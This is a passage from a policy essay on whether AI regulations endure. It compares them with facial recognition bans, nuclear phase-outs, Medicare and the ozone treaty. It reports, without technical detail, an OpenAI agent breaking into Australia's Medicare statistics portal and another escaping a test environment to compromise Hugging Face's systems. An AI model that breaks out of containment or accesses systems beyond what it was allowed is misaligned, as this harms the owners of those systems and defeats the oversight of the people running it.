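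A data center is visible and gives people a particular decision to oppose and an official to blame for it, unlike the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack. Many people also distrust the companies involved. In Millman's figures, 71% of Americans didn't trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interests when developing data centers, and this distrust was one of the main predictors of wanting regulation.

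State politicians responded quickly. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which relays a September 2026 Politico report, describes a reversal since late 2025. At that time, federal threats and the prospect of well-funded election challengers seemed likely to stop state legislation. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group, said lawmakers found the issue more attractive "as the polling got more negative." Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, had dropped a bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from the industry and the White House. After defeating a sitting state senator in 2026, he planned to bring it back.

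This looks like both routes of the thermostat model at once, with sitting legislators adjusting to opinion and voters replacing some of those who hadn't. But passing an AI law also looked less risky than it had a few months earlier, because the lawsuits President Trump had threatened had still not come.

It is less clear that anger over data centers helps frontier AI laws. Lawmakers took up model safety and independent audits in the same period, and opposition to data centers pressured even governors who had been receptive to the industry, such as Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott of Texas. But a governor could satisfy many of these voters by restricting where companies build or setting rules on who pays for the electricity, neither of which would make models safer. If construction then slowed or moved elsewhere, safety laws could lose some of their most motivated supporters.

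### When another worry takes over: facial recognition

A rule can lose support even when people still share the concern behind it. In December 2020 the New Orleans city council banned the police from using facial recognition. Critics objected to mass surveillance and to the technology's higher error rates for Black people. Murders then rose sharply, and the mayor and police wanted the tool back. In July 2022 the council voted to let officers use it to investigate violent crimes.

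Virginia loosened its rules even faster. A state law that took effect in July 2021 barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically allowed it. A year later, a new law allowed it for a list of purposes, provided the software had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests.

The thermostat model can describe these reversals as a change in P*, the amount of restriction that people and officials wanted, once they were weighing privacy against crime. The bans had not become stricter, so the reversals were not a reaction to regulation that had gone too far. A poll on privacy alone could easily have missed the danger to the bans.

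Some cities, including Boston and San Francisco, kept their bans in 2022 despite rising crime. But a ban on a useful tool is vulnerable to any emergency in which the tool might help. If a wave of cyberattacks hit hospitals, officials might want to release a powerful model that could find and fix security flaws, even if a licensing law blocked its release. There would be much less pressure to suspend a duty to publish a safety plan, because suspending it would do little to stop the attacks.

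New Orleans and Virginia also replaced their bans with conditions rather than ending regulation. Virginia added an accuracy requirement, which the ban had not needed. Supporters of a strict AI rule might keep more of it in a crisis if they decided in advance which exceptions they could accept and with what safeguards.

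## Accidents and fading fear: the case of nuclear power

Rising crime undid the facial recognition bans in New Orleans and Virginia, but emergencies can also create bans. The history of nuclear power shows what happens to such bans once people are less afraid. Sweden, Italy and Belgium decided to give up nuclear energy, then reversed the decision between 22 and 39 years later. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, even though most Germans no longer wanted them closed. Safety standards for running reactors have mostly outlasted the bans, though the American standards are now under pressure.

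### How an accident becomes law

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that makes people notice a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains that such events can reveal a policy's failures, mobilize groups to fix them and open a window for change, though not all do. The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A window is a short period when the three come together and a proposal that has stalled for years can suddenly pass.

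An accident usually leads to a law only if a proposal already exists, because attention fades faster than officials can draft complicated legislation. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress had been stuck on oil spill legislation for 14 years. The damage was highly visible, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and nuclear power already had committed supporters and opponents, who could each interpret the accident to fit their beliefs.

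After a law passes, public attention drops, much as in Downs's cycle, and the costs begin to show. With a nuclear phase-out this can take decades. A closing date 30 years away requires almost no spending when parliament sets it, and by the time the reactors are due to shut, many voters don't remember the accident. If energy prices then jump, a second policy window opens, and a proposal to repeal the law may be ready by then.

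### Germany's two reversals

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed Germany's first nuclear phase-out law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could generate. The last reactors would have reached their caps in the early 2020s. In October 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

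On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Three days later, German Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of her country's reactor lifetimes. Later that month her party, the Christian Democrats, lost an election in Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed for nearly six decades, and the Greens took over. On June 30 the lower house of parliament voted 513 to 79 to shut eight reactors for good and close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

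German reactors were no more dangerous in June 2011 than in October 2010. The government's reactor safety commission reviewed them that spring and found them better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. But voters were frightened, and the Greens were winning elections. The 2002 phase-out also provided a ready proposal, and the new timetable ended at about the same time.

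The second window opened in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe after invading Ukraine. In an August poll for the broadcaster ARD, only 15% of Germans wanted to close the last three reactors on schedule, while 41% wanted to run them for a few more months and another 41% for longer. Chancellor Olaf Scholz delayed the closure by three and a half months, to April 15, 2023. The reactors closed that day, although 59% of Germans in ARD's April poll thought closing them was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

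### Three exits that fell

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot were versions of a phase-out, and the two most popular won 39.1% and 38.7%. Parliament then set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out but let utilities finish the reactors they were building, so the number in operation rose from six to 12. Governments forced only two to close, in 1999 and 2005. Parliament dropped the 2010 deadline in 1997, and in 2010 it voted 174 to 172 to let utilities replace old reactors with new ones. It has since lifted the cap on the number of reactors and approved state aid for building them.

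In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power: who could choose sites for plants, whether to pay the towns that hosted them, and whether the state utility could take part in projects abroad. Closing reactors was not on the ballot, but between 72% and 81% of voters took the antinuclear side on each question, and the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. Italy's last two plants closed in 1990.

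Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back to Italy in 2009, and might have succeeded without Fukushima. According to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026), 94% of voters rejected new reactors in June 2011. Ten years later, a third of Italians favored reconsidering nuclear energy. In a June 2026 survey cited in ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026), about 55% supported next-generation plants, and support was strongest among younger people with no direct memory of Chernobyl. Some of this rise may come from the wording, since "next-generation" plants sound safer than the ones Italians voted against.

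The Italian Senate gave final approval to a new nuclear law on September 23, 2026, by 81 votes to 51, but the law does not authorize any reactors. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that parliament set only the aims and principles, and gave the government 12 months to issue decrees with the detailed rules. Those decrees could lead to another referendum, according to QuiFinanza's *Il ritorno del nucleare avverrà anche senza referendum* (2026). Italy also has no permanent store for the radioactive waste from its first nuclear program. ABC News put the cost of one small reactor at €3 billion to €6 billion, so investors may not want to build any even if the law survives.

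A coalition that included the Greens passed Belgium's nuclear phase-out in 2003, though not in response to any particular accident. The law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation. Later governments gave three old reactors another ten years. In March 2022, a few weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, a different coalition with Green members agreed to keep two of the newest running until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

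| Country | Decision to give up nuclear power | Main reversal | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, first exit | 2002 | 2010: longer lives for reactors | 8 years |
| Germany, second exit | 2011 | None | 15 years so far |
| Sweden | 1980 | 2010: permission to replace old reactors | 30 years |
| Italy | 1987 | 2026: law preparing for new reactors | 39 years |
| Belgium | 2003 | 2025: repeal | 22 years |

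Switzerland may be next, as its parliament has voted to lift the ban on new plants that voters approved in 2017. Opponents then collected 78,922 valid signatures, enough to force a national vote, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). Their coalition includes the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Green Liberals. It argues that new plants would cost billions, make the country dependent and hold back renewable energy, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Al via la campagna referendaria contro il ritorno al nucleare* (2026).

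### Why Germany's exit held

The state of the plants explains more of the difference between Germany and Belgium than energy prices do, because the same price shock hit both countries in 2022. Germany had closed 14 of its 17 reactors by then, and the last three supplied only about 6% of its electricity. Their owners had planned for years to shut them, and had not ordered new fuel or kept the staff for a long extension. When Belgium's government agreed to the 2035 extension, the country still had all seven of its reactors, and the last of them did not have to close for more than three years.

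Dismantling the plants has made Germany's nuclear exit harder to reverse each year. In October 2025 engineers blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria, once the country's largest nuclear plant. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but by then repealing the phase-out law would mostly have allowed companies to build new reactors, and none of the former operators wanted to.

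German parties were also unusually committed to the phase-out. The Greens had grown out of the antinuclear movement and were in government in 2022. The Christian Democrats could attack the closure, but they had passed the 2011 law, with the votes of nearly every other party. Merz governs with the Social Democrats, who helped write the first phase-out. In Belgium, by contrast, the coalition that took office in 2025 had no Green members and had promised to repeal the law.

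Still, it is too early to call Germany's exit the most durable of the four. Italy's has kept the country free of nuclear plants since 1990, and will probably do so well into the 2030s even under the new law. Yet after 36 years without a working reactor, Italy's parliament voted to bring nuclear power back. Closing plants prolongs the practical effect of a ban because new ones take so long to build, but it doesn't stop people from changing their minds about the law.

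The same lag can work against a repeal. Belgium closed two more reactors in the months after it abolished its phase-out, because nobody had prepared to keep them open. A ban is thus most likely to last if it takes effect early and in stages, while people still feel the fear that produced it. Sweden instead set a late deadline, and its reactors were still running when that deadline came up for debate.

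### Safety standards after Three Mile Island

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, required better operator training, clearer control rooms, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Utilities had already begun canceling reactor orders because of rising costs, so these rules applied mainly to plants that were running or partly built.

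The rules then survived large swings in public opinion. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favored nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025, but Congress did not abolish the standards. Both sides found them useful, because opponents wanted safer reactors and supporters needed to show that reactors were already safe. The industry also had a reason to accept them, since companies knew after 1979 that an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against the whole industry.

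Several American states banned new reactors while federal safety standards applied in all of them throughout, so the two kinds of rules can be compared within one country. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. California's 1976 ban on new plants remains in force until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the waste, but in 2022 the legislature voted to keep the state's last nuclear plant open for five more years.

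Sweden had a similar experience. In the 1980s, while its phase-out was official policy, it required every reactor to have a filter that would trap most of the radioactive material if operators had to release steam in an accident. The filters stayed after Sweden abandoned the phase-out. After Fukushima, Swedish regulators ordered plants to install an independent cooling system by the end of 2020. This requirement contributed to more closures than the phase-out had. The owners of four older reactors chose to close them, partly to avoid paying for the upgrade, although low electricity prices and a tax on reactors also mattered.

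A government that lifts a ban can set new standards at the same time, as Virginia did with facial recognition. Italy's 2026 law provides for an independent nuclear safety authority, which the country would have little need for without reactors.

But counting the rules still in force makes standards look more durable than they are. People notice when a ban is lifted because it is a single rule, but standards consist of thousands of provisions, and an agency can relax some of them without most voters hearing about it. After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff proposed requiring American plants to be ready for floods and earthquakes as severe as the latest estimates suggested. In 2019, almost eight years after the accident, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to leave that requirement out of the final rule.

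Larger changes came in 2024 and 2025, when public support for nuclear power was near its peak. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 in June 2024, cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to overhaul its regulations in the same period. He also told it to reconsider the assumption behind many of its limits, that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. In June he fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

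None of these changes abolished the safety standards, and some may be sensible, since the commission had a reputation for being slow. But deadlines affect how much checking an agency can do, and a new assumption about radiation could loosen many limits at once. Standards have outlasted bans in that they are still in force, but whether they keep their practical effect depends on the agency. Agencies tend to come under pressure to be less strict when an industry is popular and years have passed without an accident.

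A government that wanted more AI investment could loosen AI audits in the same way, by shortening the time allowed for them or appointing more lenient reviewers.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In 2026 Australia became a test case for how an AI incident affects lawmaking. Its government had considered mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI but dropped them in a national plan published in December 2025. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) described a new emphasis on attracting investment in data centers. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quoted the plan as saying that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

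On June 18, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs, but it did not tell the Australian authorities until September 10. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

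Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of their disappointment at the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. On November 10, about seven weeks later, Albanese announced a plan for binding standards and a regulator to enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists what frontier AI companies would have to do:

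- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes

The last of these guards against drift if someone keeps the standards up to date. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offense. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offense would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

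The government was already planning AI rules before it knew about the breach. In July, Albanese had announced an Office of AI and a single national framework, as Scimex's *Expert Reaction* recorded. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency*, a critical commentary on the speech, noted that the office would coordinate standards due to become law the following year. Parliament had also set up a committee on AI in August. This fits Kingdon's account well. The breach didn't put AI regulation on the agenda, but it probably made the planned rules stricter and gave the government a reason to explain them in terms of safety.

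The breach also brought the main parties closer together. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the committee, which had members from both, recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. OpenAI had just apologized for reporting late, so it was poorly placed to oppose such a rule. It might fight harder against criminal liability or against letting officials block a model.

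Australia has not yet legislated, however. The government plans to do so in 2027, but as of November it had not set a date for the bill or the size of the penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the review itself creates no new duty. Germany had a binding law 16 weeks after Fukushima, while Australia will need well over a year from the breach if the bill comes late in 2027. Attention could fade in that time, and the case for investment remains. The same parliamentary committee backed building data centers and training frontier models in Australia, as Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported.

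### Where AI differs from nuclear power

AI has not yet had an accident like Fukushima. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and the data it exposed was aggregated and has since become public. The breach is more like Three Mile Island, in that the alarm came mostly from what might have happened. A series of small incidents could keep attention high for longer than one large accident. But it could also lead people to believe that AI agents sometimes misbehave without doing much harm.

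Where an incident happens also seems to matter. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Technically, this was at least as alarming as the Medicare breach. But the Medicare breach involved a public service that nearly every Australian uses, and it was the one the prime minister raised at the United Nations.

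Most Europeans who voted against nuclear power had also never been inside a reactor, and they still had electricity after the reactors closed. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people use AI themselves, so the drawbacks that took decades to appear in Sweden could appear within days of an AI ban, and a backlash would probably come much sooner too.

Physically closing its reactors did much to protect Germany's nuclear exit, because replacing them would take many years and billions of euros. A government that banned AI would have nothing comparable to close, except perhaps data centers. A company that had stopped offering a model could restore it from a stored copy in an afternoon, and if the model was openly available, people abroad would have kept using it.

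Nuclear accidents are also much harder to hide than AI incidents. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted there was an accident. An AI agent that breaks into a computer may leave no trace that outsiders can recognize, so the public often depends on the developer to disclose it. A duty to report incidents could therefore help maintain support for itself, because each report would remind lawmakers why they wanted the duty. Australia had no such duty in 2026. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon.

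## How a rule gains defenders

If incident reports keep lawmakers interested in incident reporting, they help preserve the rule that requires them. Most rules need more support, and they are more likely to survive a hostile period when some people would lose money, work or protection without them. A law can create such a group, but this usually takes years and works better for pensions than for safety rules.

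### How a law creates its own lobby

In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) named two routes of policy feedback. Resource effects give people the means or a reason to defend a policy, and interpretive effects change how they see an issue.

Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people, is an example of a resource effect. Every retiree gains if someone defends Medicare in Congress, whether or not they help, so few have a reason to pay dues to a lobby. But Medicare doesn't cover everything, and the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) offered its members cheap insurance to fill the gaps. Millions of people joined, many of them for the insurance, and AARP became one of the country's most powerful lobbies. Older Americans had no major organization of their own before Medicare, according to Econofact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock*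 (2021).

Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Johnson expected Medicare's beneficiaries to mobilize. Some of the program's sponsors also hoped it would lead to public insurance for other groups, but it didn't. People who defend their own benefit don't necessarily support the wider cause.

Small differences in a program's design can determine which groups organize. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join a union. Pierson cites research showing that union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level in countries with this arrangement. In the 1930s, Sweden and the United States both intervened to help farmers. Sweden's price supports appealed to small farmers, who allied with industrial workers. The American program mobilized richer farmers, whose federation often worked with conservatives in Congress.

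Interpretive effects are harder to observe. A law that makes AI developers publish a plan for preventing biological attacks also signals to the public that such attacks are a serious possibility and that prevention is the developer's job. If voters take this for granted, repealing the law will look like removing a protection. They might instead conclude that the problem is solved and stop thinking about it.

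The same process can organize opponents. American regulations of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, so executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers or grocers discovered a common interest and formed groups such as the Business Roundtable. A frontier AI law is less likely to unite business because it covers so few companies.

### Reforms that lasted

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after they passed. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as reforms that served the general public and had no powerful interest group behind them. The cases included tax reform, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading. Patashnik argued that the reforms that lasted destroyed the old "policy subsystem", meaning the agencies, committees and lobbies that had run things, and changed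 who had a stake in the outcome.

Airline deregulation dismantled the old system and gave airlines a stake in the new one. Until 1978 a federal board controlled fares and routes. Congress removed those controls and then closed the board, so airlines that missed the old system had no agency to lobby for its return. New airlines entered the market, and older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. These investments made sense only if competition continued. By contrast, the 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the committees and lobbyists that had produced the old tax breaks stayed in place, and new ones soon appeared.

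In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik emphasized investments that are hard to reverse. He also thought that organized groups usually matter more to a policy's long-term survival than its poll numbers when it passed. If so, the large majorities for AI regulation in 2026 protect it less than they seem to, and the companies and professions that come to depend on the rules will probably matter more.

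### Why safety rules attract fewer defenders

People rarely fight for a benefit they can't see. Public health regulations that slightly reduce the spread of disease, to use Patashnik's example, struggle to attract a broad coalition even if they do a lot of good.

The Obama administration's 2009 stimulus included a large payroll tax cut for the middle class, but few Americans knew about it when they voted in 2010, according to Econofact. If voters can miss a tax cut, preventing a cyberattack through an AI audit has little chance of winning their votes.

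A rule also has more trouble gaining defenders when its burdens come before its benefits. The Affordable Care Act canceled some existing insurance plans early on, while several of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. An AI safety law has a similar problem, since a developer pays for an audit this year, but the disaster it might prevent could be many years away or might never have happened anyway.

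Some regulations have beneficiaries who know what they would lose. The Affordable Care Act stopped insurers from charging people more because they were already ill. People with diabetes or a history of cancer could see how this helped them, and the provision was popular from the start and survived. The requirement to buy insurance was unpopular, and Congress eliminated the penalty for ignoring it. This suggests that AI rules are more likely to last if they protect identifiable people, such as children who use chatbots or employees who report dangers, than if they guard against catastrophes that would hurt everyone.

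### What the evidence shows

Pierson himself warned that nobody knew how common feedback effects were. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen 2019) gathered 578 estimates from 65 published studies of how policies affect ordinary people's political attitudes and participation. Most of the estimates that Larsen could test were not statistically significant, so they could easily have arisen by chance.

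Larsen could convert 94 of the estimates to a common scale, and their average effect was 0.13. Roughly, this means that a one standard deviation increase in a policy was associated with a change of 0.13 standard deviations in the outcome, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The largest effect was 0.73.

Policies affected political participation more than general political attitudes. This fits the AARP case, in which people became better organized without necessarily changing their views. Surprisingly, Larsen found no evidence that effects were stronger among people with personal experience of a policy.

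These results apply only loosely to AI rules. Most of the studies concerned welfare, education or health care, and only a few looked at regulation, such as smoking bans. Most also used data from a single point in time, which can't show support building over the years. Larsen left out unpublished work, and since journals tend to prefer positive findings, the true average may be even lower. But the review covered only the general public, so it didn't test whether policies create strong interest groups, which is the part of the theory that matters most for a technical rule.

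### Do policies really build their own support?

Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums challenges the theory more directly, because it attributes the persistence of policies to fading attention rather than to support they had created. Most of the measures that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later, which also fits this explanation, since a policy that never took effect can't have gained defenders.

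Both accounts could be right about different moments in a law's life. A forgotten law doesn't need defenders, because nobody is attacking it. Defenders become important when the law draws attention again, as the Affordable Care Act did when Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017. By then millions of people depended on its expansion of Medicaid, and many governors, hospitals and insurers also supported the expansion. Few of the policies in Freitas-Groff's sample probably faced an attack on that scale.

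A policy can also gain defenders without changing anyone's opinion of it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris developed a theory in which a policy leads its beneficiaries to take actions that make it more valuable to them later. Suppose an AI company spends heavily on systems to pass an audit. Its executives may still think the audit law was a mistake, but repeal would mainly help competitors that had not spent the money. A poll asking whether the executives approved of the law would not show that they had this reason to defend it.

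Researchers could test this by comparing laws that have organized beneficiaries with similar laws that don't, in years when public attention surges back. The laws without beneficiaries should fall more often if defenders matter, and at about the same rate as the others if only attention matters. AI laws are too new for such a test, but an older environmental rule shows how defenders can emerge from the industry a rule restricts.

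### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The industry fought the idea. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers already had cheap alternatives, and many consumers had stopped buying the cans. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. DuPont looked for substitutes but cut back its research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. Around the same time, producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance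 for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist new rules.

Their position changed in 1986, when the Alliance and DuPont both endorsed international limits. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and an environmental group's lawsuit was pushing the American government toward new rules. American producers feared rules that would bind them but not their European competitors, and a treaty would bind both. It would also create a market for substitutes, which large chemical companies with strong research departments were well placed to supply.

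The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont still refused to stop making them. Later that month, after a new scientific assessment found that ozone was declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase them out. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they moved the deadline for industrialized countries to 1996.

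The backlash came in 1995, when Republicans in the new House majority introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out of CFCs. Some of these Republicans disputed the science. But companies had already built factories for the substitutes and redesigned their products, so they had little reason to want CFCs back. None of the bills became law.

In 1986 DuPont had promising substitutes for CFCs but no commercial product for most uses, and it expected to need about five more years. The prospect of regulation made investing in them worthwhile, and the investment then gave the company a reason to defend the regulation. The alarming science also contributed to DuPont's support for the treaty, and CFCs were only about 2% of its sales, so it could afford to give them up.

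The phaseout of methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same treaty, had fewer such defenders. Many American farmers, including California's strawberry growers, said they had no good replacement. Industrialized countries were supposed to stop most uses in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for its farmers for more than a decade after that.

### Who might defend AI rules

Auditors are the most obvious candidates to defend a rule, and accounting offers a precedent. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made public companies pay outside auditors to check their financial controls. Businesses complained about the cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies, but larger ones still had to comply. AI auditors will have less political influence than accountants, whose profession has thousands of corporate clients. A frontier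 AI law covers only a few developers, so losing one client could ruin an auditing firm.

Compliance staff at AI developers know the rules best, and their jobs depend partly on those rules. They also make compliance cheaper over time, which weakens the case for repeal. But their employer can dismiss them, and they are unlikely to lobby against its wishes.

Insurers could become stronger allies. American fire insurers had to pay for fires, so in the 1890s they helped fund the organization that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. An insurer that covers damage from AI would want incident reports and audits to help it set prices. But if courts or legislators shield developers from lawsuits, there will be little liability to insure, and insurers can also decline to cover AI at all.

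Government testing institutes have expert staff and can explain to legislators what would be lost without them. Officials at the Social Security Administration did this effectively for decades. But an institute's staff answer to the governing party and can't openly campaign against it. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, which suggests they protect themselves by adapting to new governments.

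Whistleblowers are few, but they can supply evidence of harm that nearly happened, which is what AI safety rules most lack. California's 2025 law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Someone who has used that protection would make a persuasive witness against repeal.

Parents' groups can reach far more voters. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted a supporter of regulation who argued that people want government guardrails when they see a technology harming their children and communities. Parents who believe a chatbot hurt their child will fight hard to keep a child-safety law. They have much less reason to defend an audit for biological weapons risks, and, as with Medicare, success on one issue may not carry over to the other. Legislators could link the two by putting both duties in one law, but that would also give opponents more to attack.

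### Developers who want rules

The AI companies are the potential defenders with the most money and expertise. In June 2026, some of them began asking the federal government for more formal regulation, after a month in which it controlled their products with little explanation.

President Trump planned to sign the executive order on voluntary model reviews in May, but Lawfare reported that he called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Former White House adviser David Sacks had called him that morning, reportedly with concerns that some people in the industry shared. Trump signed an order in June. Before it took effect, the government imposed export controls that blocked the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump's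 shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of interventions in individual companies with few published standards.

A trade group representing leading AI companies told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Company representatives also feared that pressing the White House could lead to more controls. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that executives at frontier companies considered the new approach more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. PYMNTS, summarizing the same Politico report, attributed a similar comparison to Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser. The request for a formal process is therefore better documented than any preference for Biden's rules.

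The companies' reasons resemble those of American CFC producers in 1986. The AI companies preferred a written rule to an unpredictable government that could block a product at any time. A researcher at Georgetown University told Fortune (2026) in August that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" was having a chilling effect on the American industry. Some of the same executives might lose interest in a statute if the realistic alternative were no regulation.

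By September, technology executives were publicly calling for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. The industry was also divided. In October, ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) described founders and venture capitalists who were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. A large developer that already publishes safety plans and tests its models loses little from a law that requires both, and gains if its rivals must do the same. A startup would have to take on those costs for the first time, which its investors would rather avoid.

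### Defending the wrong thing

Businesses that benefit from a rule may defend it even if it does little for safety. An auditor can earn the same fee for a superficial check as for a thorough one, and a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer the superficial one. Established companies may also support a rule because it burdens smaller competitors. In Coate and Morris's theory, a policy can persist even when a different policy would have left some people better off and nobody worse off.

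Pierson describes a related danger, which researchers call regulatory capture. When a policy depends on information and expertise that an industry controls, the industry gains influence over the policy. AI regulators are highly vulnerable to capture because developers have the models, the computers and many of the leading experts.

The ozone treaty had this problem too. Many of the new refrigerants were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Companies that had invested in them had a reason to keep selling them, and the treaty's members did not agree to phase them down until 2016. By then some producers had patented replacements and supported the phase-down.

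But self-interested defenders can still be useful if they gain more from a strict rule than from a weak one. Companies that made CFC substitutes sold more of them each time governments tightened the limits. AI auditors would have no such incentive if developers could hire and fire them at will. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that auditors would not win business by being lenient. Exempting small developers, as frontier AI laws largely do, reduces the risk that big companies will use the rules against startups.

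A weak rule can also give people the expertise to run a stronger one. Econofact cites American laws on tradable pollution permits, which created expertise that later climate proposals drew on. The Montreal Protocol went further by requiring regular scientific reviews and letting its members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. A weak AI law with similar provisions could become stricter as evidence accumulated. Without those provisions, the law's defenders might be content to leave it unchanged.

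## How a rule turns the public against itself

A rule can gain defenders and still fall if it annoys more people than it wins over. From August 1973, American regulators required that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Belt use roughly doubled in those cars, but Congress outlawed the requirement in October 1974. Thermostatic opinion doesn't explain the reversal, because drivers had not asked for the device in the first place. The rule created its own opponents, a process called self-undermining feedback.

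### How policies create opponents

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three mechanisms of self-undermining feedback:

- Unexpected losses: a policy turns out to hurt organized groups in ways they did not foresee when it passed.
- Politicians and loss-averse voters: people tend to mind a loss more than they welcome a gain of the same size, so a politician can win votes by pointing to what a policy has taken away, even if it has given more in return.
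- A wider menu of alternatives: people put up with a burdensome policy while they see no other way to do the job, and stop once somebody offers one.

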